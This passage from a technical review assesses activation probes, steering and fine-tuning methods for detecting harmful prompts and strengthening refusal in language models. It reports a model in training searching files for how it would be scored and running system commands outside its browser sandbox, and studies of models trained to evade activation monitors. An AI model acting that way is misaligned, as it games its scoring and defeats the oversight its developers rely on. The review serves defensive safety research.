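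| Model and detector | No attack | Forced opening of the reply | Optimised text added | Prompt rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, linear probe | 99.0% | 96.5% | 82.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B, linear probe | 98.7% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |
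| Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% |

SALO was much more consistent than the linear probe. The two had similar AUCs on XSTest (0.93 to 0.95 for SALO, 0.93 to 0.97 for the probe), so a test without attacks would not have revealed the difference.

It is less clear that SALO works because it follows a path of refusal signals. When Hu and colleagues replaced its filters in Llama with ones that cover a single token in a single layer, it still caught 98% of rewritten prompts and 80% of prompts with added text. When they kept the original filters but averaged the responses instead of taking the strongest, detection of rewritten prompts fell from 100% to 0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking the strongest response, much as it did in Gemini. The detector may also be detecting harm rather than refusal, since ordinary training prompts rarely separate the two.

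Hu and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade both SALO and the model's own refusals. SALO detected 84.3% of these prompts. Only 7% of the attempts produced harmful content, and the rest often failed because the prompt had lost its original meaning. The attack prioritized evasion over eliciting harmful content, so one that balanced the two differently might do more damage. McKenzie and colleagues caution that attackers, usually with access to a model's internals, can shape its activations to escape linear probes, so critical decisions shouldn't depend on a single probe.

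SALO also can't detect a request written in a code that the model doesn't understand, because the model then never represents the harm. Hu and colleagues have no evidence about models with 70 billion parameters or more. A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but they expect the rate there to be negligible because ordinary prompts are less alarming than XSTest's harmless ones. They did not measure it.

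Changing the text that the model reads can also make a probe generalise better. One example is the classification instruction that had helped Gemma rank prompts from new sources. David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, placed it after the user's message, read the probe at the end of the instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's reply. This adds little computation, because the instruction is only 29 tokens long and the model can reuse its work on the rest of the conversation.

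On datasets left out of the probe's training, the instruction raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations. To find out why, the researchers varied the content of the instruction.

| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
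| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Surprisingly, meaningless labels helped about as much as real ones. Asking the model to classify anything seems to arrange its activations more consistently across datasets. Naming the real categories did help at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and performance at that rate matters more in practice than the AUC. The benefit extended to probes that pool over many tokens, although the best wording varied by probe.

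The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest and small in Qwen, whose AUC was already high. An improvement of a few points is useful but doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks.

### Watching a model in training

A probe for misuse needs labelled examples of the misuse. These are hard to get when a developer wants to know what a new model might be doing wrong during training, since some of the behaviour may be new. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored training with SAE features instead. It picked features for a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without really doing the task). It later added features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

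Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activity. It flagged a transcript if that activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found a way to run system commands through another program. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

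The third example revealed a fault in the training. The task required the model to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them. The solution was valid, so a check of the final output might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally important.

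These examples show that the method can find problems worth fixing, but not how many it misses. It misses any behaviour that activates none of the chosen features. A threshold at the top 1% also flags about 1% of transcripts for each feature, even if the model does nothing wrong. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% of transcripts would have at least one flag, so most of the effort goes into sorting the flagged transcripts. The flags help prioritise transcripts for review, but they don't measure how often the model misbehaves.

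The volume of data is another difficulty. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters unrelated to safety, according to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The post also describes experiments with SAEs that read the average activation over a whole turn of the conversation. Averaging leaves far fewer features to interpret, but it could hide a brief signal, just as it made the Gemini probes miss short attacks in long prompts.

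Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found through this monitoring, but it never used the features' activity directly as a training signal.

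## Steering and training on the signal

A monitor can block a harmful answer, but it doesn't make the model less likely to write one. Developers can instead try to strengthen the danger signal inside the model, so that it refuses more reliably when it recognises harm. They can do this temporarily, by adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs, or permanently, by changing its weights.

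### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Adding a refusal direction to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too, whichever kind of refusal the direction comes from. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed steering only when a check on the activations detects harm. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector $c$ for the check and a behaviour vector $v$ to cause refusal:

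$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\cos(h_k, c)| > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation at the layer chosen for the check, and $\theta$ is the threshold. In some layers the inequality is reversed, and in practice the comparison includes a small non-linear adjustment.

The two vectors come from different data. For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues attached typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies to 100 harmless instructions, then compared the activations over those openings. For the harm condition, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories with harmless ones. CAST can therefore work even if the direction used to detect harm is bad at causing refusal. It also allows narrower rules, such as refusing everything except legal questions. In one example, ordinary steering made a small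 Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST the model answered, but it wrongly named the European Union as the first country.

Conditional steering inherits the mistakes of its check. If the check triggers on a share $t$ of prompts, and the model refuses a share $r_1$ of prompts with steering and $r_0$ without it, then roughly

$$\text{refusal rate} = t\,r_1 + (1-t)\,r_0.$$

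Suppose the check triggers on 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and steering makes the model refuse 95% of the prompts that trigger it. If the unsteered model refuses 30% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, the steered model will refuse 82% and 11%. Stronger steering can't increase refusals of the harmful prompts that the check misses.

According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which used CAST's official software, CAST checks for harm only while the model processes the prompt. The check should still trigger when an attacker forces the opening of the reply, because this doesn't change the harm measured in the prompt. It can't respond to harm that is detectable only in the reply.

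Other methods replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a variable steering strength. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) steers in proportion to the activation's projection onto the refusal direction, and does not steer when that projection is negative. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer sets the strength using both a harm direction and a refusal direction.

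*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds $\lambda\Delta h$ to each activation $h$, where the matrix $\Delta$ is trained so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction $r$ for harmful ones. $\Delta$ can respond only to directions in which a sample of harmless activations has almost no component, so the method protects only harmless prompts that resemble the sample. Suppose every harmless activation in the sample has a second coordinate of 0, while harmful prompts give (1, 2). $\Delta$ can then ignore the first coordinate and map a second coordinate of 2 to $r$. If a new harmless prompt gives (1, 1), perhaps because it mentions a weapon, $\Delta h$ will be half of $r$.

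### Harmless requests close to harmful ones

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on such borderline requests. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each request, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the request's structure and five reused its alarming words. The table averages the results over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

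| Method | Harmful requests and variants refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 2% | – |
| Steering on every prompt | 90% | 48% | −16 |
| CAST | 73% | 20% | −1 |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% | −7 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% | −6 |

All the selective methods kept most of the benefit of steering every prompt, with much smaller side effects. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer beat CAST on both kinds of request but did more damage to general ability. AlphaSteer lowered MMLU scores by about 10 points in two of the four models, so its sample of harmless prompts evidently did not protect performance on exam questions well.

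The damage can also fail to show up on a general test. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, but its refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose by 26 points. Exam questions probably rarely trigger CAST's check, whereas these prompts often do. AlphaSteer's false refusals on the same model came mostly from requests that shared a harmful prompt's structure rather than its words. The test prompts are deliberately difficult, so these rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic.

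### Why a direction that reads well may steer poorly

A probe should rely on whatever most cleanly separates harmful from harmless prompts, but steering has to change the information that later layers use, which may be different.

Suppose harm raises the first coordinate of an activation by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between prompts, and raises the second by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe weights each coordinate by its difference divided by its variance. The weights are 1/3 and 100, so the probe depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. If refusal depends on the first coordinate, adding a vector of length 3 along the probe's direction has little effect, because it moves that coordinate by only 0.01. Adding a vector of the same length along the difference in means, (3, 1), moves it by 2.8.

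The effect of steering may also depend on the input's starting point. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) argues that the average direction from safe to unsafe prompts may work poorly for an input far from the safe average, and instead steers each input directly towards the unsafe average. Depth may also matter if, as Ganguli and Moraffah conclude, early layers register harm while late MLPs shape the output.

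These are mostly arguments about what could go wrong, but experiments do show that steering is unreliable. In Kwon's small model, the harm direction restored refusal for only about half of the attacked prompts. When Chu and colleagues added a refusal direction to models under attack, the share of safe answers rose from 59% to 96% in Qwen3-4B but only from 81% to 82% in Llama-3-8B.

### HARC

HARC, a fine-tuning method published in July 2026, tries to make harm recognition and refusal rise together. It uses the harm and refusal directions that *HARC* found in prompts and replies. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harm direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the template. Training minimises

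$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

on harmful prompts, and on harmless ones

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

If a harmful prompt has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all from the refusal reading, so training raises only that reading. The same loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and a further term, with ten times the weight of the others, trains it to keep its original predictions on harmless ones. Training changes only small added matrices, which have about 1% as many parameters as the model. It recomputes the directions every 200 steps because they change during training.

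The two readings rise together because training raises both on the same prompts, not because the formula links them. However, the harm and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them.

*HARC* compared the method with the original models and five other ways of making them safer, using four attacks on 100 harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate refusals, and preference training (DPO) trains it to favour safe answers over unsafe ones. RepBend and circuit breakers train the model to change its activations on harmful text. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper rescaled the average to 0–1. It calls this average an attack success rate, but 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was slightly harmful. Each table cell gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B first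 and Qwen2.5-7B second.

| Method | Harm score | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.43 / 0.63 | 10.9% / 9.1% | 0.668 / 0.714 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.16 / 0.26 | 23.9% / 33.9% | 0.647 / 0.630 |
| Preference training | 0.07 / 0.32 | 48.8% / 16.5% | 0.645 / 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.12 / 0.51 | 11.3% / 5.7% | 0.666 / 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.08 / 0.02 | 87.8% / 100% | 0.551 / 0.462 |
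| CAST | 0.36 / 0.59 | 28.3% / 12.6% | 0.559 / 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.09 / 0.13 | 3.5% / 2.6% | 0.670 / 0.717 |

HARC has the best overall results, especially on Qwen, where the only method with a lower harm score refused every safe prompt. Its lead over circuit breakers on Llama is small. The comparison with CAST is unfair because *HARC* ran CAST with settings from a demonstration instead of tuning it. Canesse and colleagues found that CAST with tuned settings raised the same Llama model's refusals of harmful requests from 31% to 82% with almost no loss on MMLU, although they did not disguise the requests with these attacks.

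*HARC* also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributes. With only refusal training and the term that preserves predictions, the harm score averaged over three of the attacks was 0.23 on Llama and 0.40 on Qwen. The full method cut this to 0.12 and 0.17, so adding the readings helped. Using only the prompt readings did equally well on Llama and slightly better on Qwen (0.15). This counts against the argument that a model needs training on the reply to resist attacks that hide harm in the prompt. The reply readings mainly reduced false refusals, and on Llama they changed the result by only about one XSTest prompt compared with the prompt-only version. None of the variants used random directions, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit depends on using harm and refusal directions.

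The attack that hides a request in code remained the most successful. HARC reduced its harm score only from 0.35 to 0.29 on Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 on Qwen. *HARC* attributes the small reductions to the lack of a harm signal to strengthen.

On models with about 70 billion parameters, the average harm score fell from 0.62 to 0.06 for Llama and from 0.52 to 0.15 for Qwen. However, false refusals on CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen. These increases are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of over-refusal as close to the original level.

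Someone who can retrain the model can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples, while undoing circuit breakers takes about 400. A narrow change to the activations preserves the model's other abilities but is easy to reverse. *HARC* did not test prompts designed by attackers who know about the method.

### Scaling up the refusal circuit

Chu and colleagues strengthen the path from harm to refusal without any training. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, and scored each attention head by how much more attention the last token pays to that word when it is harmful:

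$$D = \text{average of } \big(A_{\text{harmful}} - A_{\text{neutral}}\big),$$

where $A$ is the attention from the last token to the word that differs. The heads with the highest scores are harm-detecting heads. To find refusal heads and MLP neurons, they looked for components whose output points along the refusal direction while the model writes a refusal. They then permanently doubled the output weights of the top 3% of each kind of head and, in some models, multiplied those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5.

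Chu and colleagues tested each edited model with an attack that adds text to a harmful prompt, optimising the text afresh against that model. Across six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of safe answers rose from 43% before editing to about 70% after. The share rose from 77% to 98% in Llama-3 but only from 10% to 18% in Guanaco. A person who did not know which model wrote each answer rated 68% of a sample from the original models safe, compared with 94% from the edited ones, so the gain is not an artefact of the automatic judge.

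The edited models also refused harmless OR-Bench prompts more often in five of the six cases, by 7 to 17 points. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 32% to 48%, which is too large a change to call marginal, as Chu and colleagues do. They report an average loss of 1.7 points on four tests of ability, but their results for each model average to a loss of about 2.0. Qwen2.5 lost 7.7 points on a test of physical reasoning.

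The harm-detecting heads seem to respond to more than alarming words. In three models, they contributed only 26% to 34% as much to the refusal direction on harmless OR-Bench prompts as on harmful ones.

Stronger scaling is not always safer. In Qwen3, with the refusal heads doubled and the neurons unchanged, 94% of answers were safe when the harm-detecting heads were doubled, 59% when they were tripled and 2% when they were quadrupled. The MMLU score had already fallen from 73% to 43% at triple strength, so the edit was probably breaking the model. When Anthropic steered risky-action features, the effects also changed direction with strength, but at strengths that left the text coherent.

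### Circuit breakers after 2024

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, an early attempt to act on harmful representations through training. The method trains the model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones, rather than teaching it to refuse particular prompts. In principle this should work against any attack, because the model can't easily continue a harmful answer without the activations that support it.

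Later tests found that circuit breakers don't protect every model against every attack. In *HARC*'s comparison, they worked well on Llama-3.1 with almost no side effects. On Qwen2.5 they reduced the harm score only from 0.63 to 0.51, even after longer and stronger training, and did nothing against one of the four attacks. Chu and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised the share of safe answers in Mistral from 44% to 74% but lowered it in Llama-3 from 84% to 65%. The two Llama results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different Llama versions and attacks.

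### Costs and gains on one footing

No study has compared all these methods, but each of the main comparisons includes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of the original harm that each method removed,

$$1 - \frac{\text{harm after}}{\text{harm before}},$$

with the change in refusals of harmless prompts and in MMLU, both in percentage points. Harm means unrefused harmful requests for Canesse and colleagues, the rescaled harm score for *HARC*, and unsafe answers for Chu and colleagues.

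| Test | Method | Harm removed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canesse and colleagues | Steering on every prompt | 83% | +49.3 | −6.2 |
| Canesse and colleagues | CAST, tuned | 73% | +26.3 | −0.1 |
| Canesse and colleagues | AlphaSteer | 82% | +23.3 | −2.5 |
| Canesse and colleagues | AdaSteer | 83% | +31.8 | −5.8 |
| *HARC* | CAST, demonstration settings | 17% | +17.4 | −1.4 |
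| *HARC* | Circuit breakers | 72% | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| *HARC* | HARC | 79% | −7.4 | −0.1 |
| Chu and colleagues | Weight scaling | 91% | +6.5 | −3.5 |

Only rows from the same test are directly comparable. CAST removed 73% of the harm in one test and 17% in another, so the settings and the prompts can matter more than the method. The training methods seem to cause far fewer false refusals than steering, but they were tested on easier harmless prompts than the neighbours in *PatchBench*. Running HARC and circuit breakers on those neighbours would show how much of that advantage remains on harder prompts.

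There is less evidence about unseen kinds of harm, because most of these tests change how a request is disguised rather than what it asks for. Chu and colleagues did test a separate collection of harmful requests, using attack prompts from another language model trained to write them. Scaling up both kinds of head and the neurons raised the share of safe answers from 36% to 85% in Mistral, but lowered it from 63% to 49% in Llama-3 and hardly changed it in Qwen3. A gain on one collection doesn't guarantee a gain on another, even in the same model.

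### Training on a signal that a monitor reads

If developers train a model to produce a particular probe reading, that reading may stop being a reliable sign of what the model represents. For example, if they penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can learn either to deceive less or to represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect, and detections would fall in both cases.

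*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to evade monitors of their activations. The models learned to evade monitors that take the mean or median score over tokens, but attention probes and monitors that use the highest score remained effective. Newly trained probes also caught more of the evasive outputs than the original ones did, so training had hidden the signal from some detectors without removing it completely.

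Researchers disagree about whether safety training should use internal signals. Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues that these signals could help specify behaviour that is hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model acted well only because it was being watched. Critics in the replies want to keep the signals out of training so that they can serve as an independent test. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* supports some research of this kind but agrees with the critics that language models shouldn't be trained on internal signals in the straightforward way.

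Nanda is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe during training than about methods that keep it fixed. A model trained against a fixed probe might only move the signal, and a new probe could probably find it again. If the probe is regularly retrained to track the signal, training may make the signal unreadable to any probe. Nanda wants experiments to test this prediction.

HARC recomputes its directions every 200 steps, which resembles the practice Nanda warns about. But it rewards the model for a strong harm reading on harmful prompts, so training doesn't push the model to hide harm there. A more likely problem is that the harm reading becomes less useful as a backup. Before training, a persona attack could suppress refusal but leave the harm reading high, so a monitor could still catch the attack. If the two signals now rise and fall together, an attack that suppresses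 refusal may also suppress the harm reading, and the monitor would fail on the same prompts as the model. One could check this by training a new probe on a HARC model, using harmful prompts from other sources, and counting how many of the harmful requests it flags among those the model still answers.
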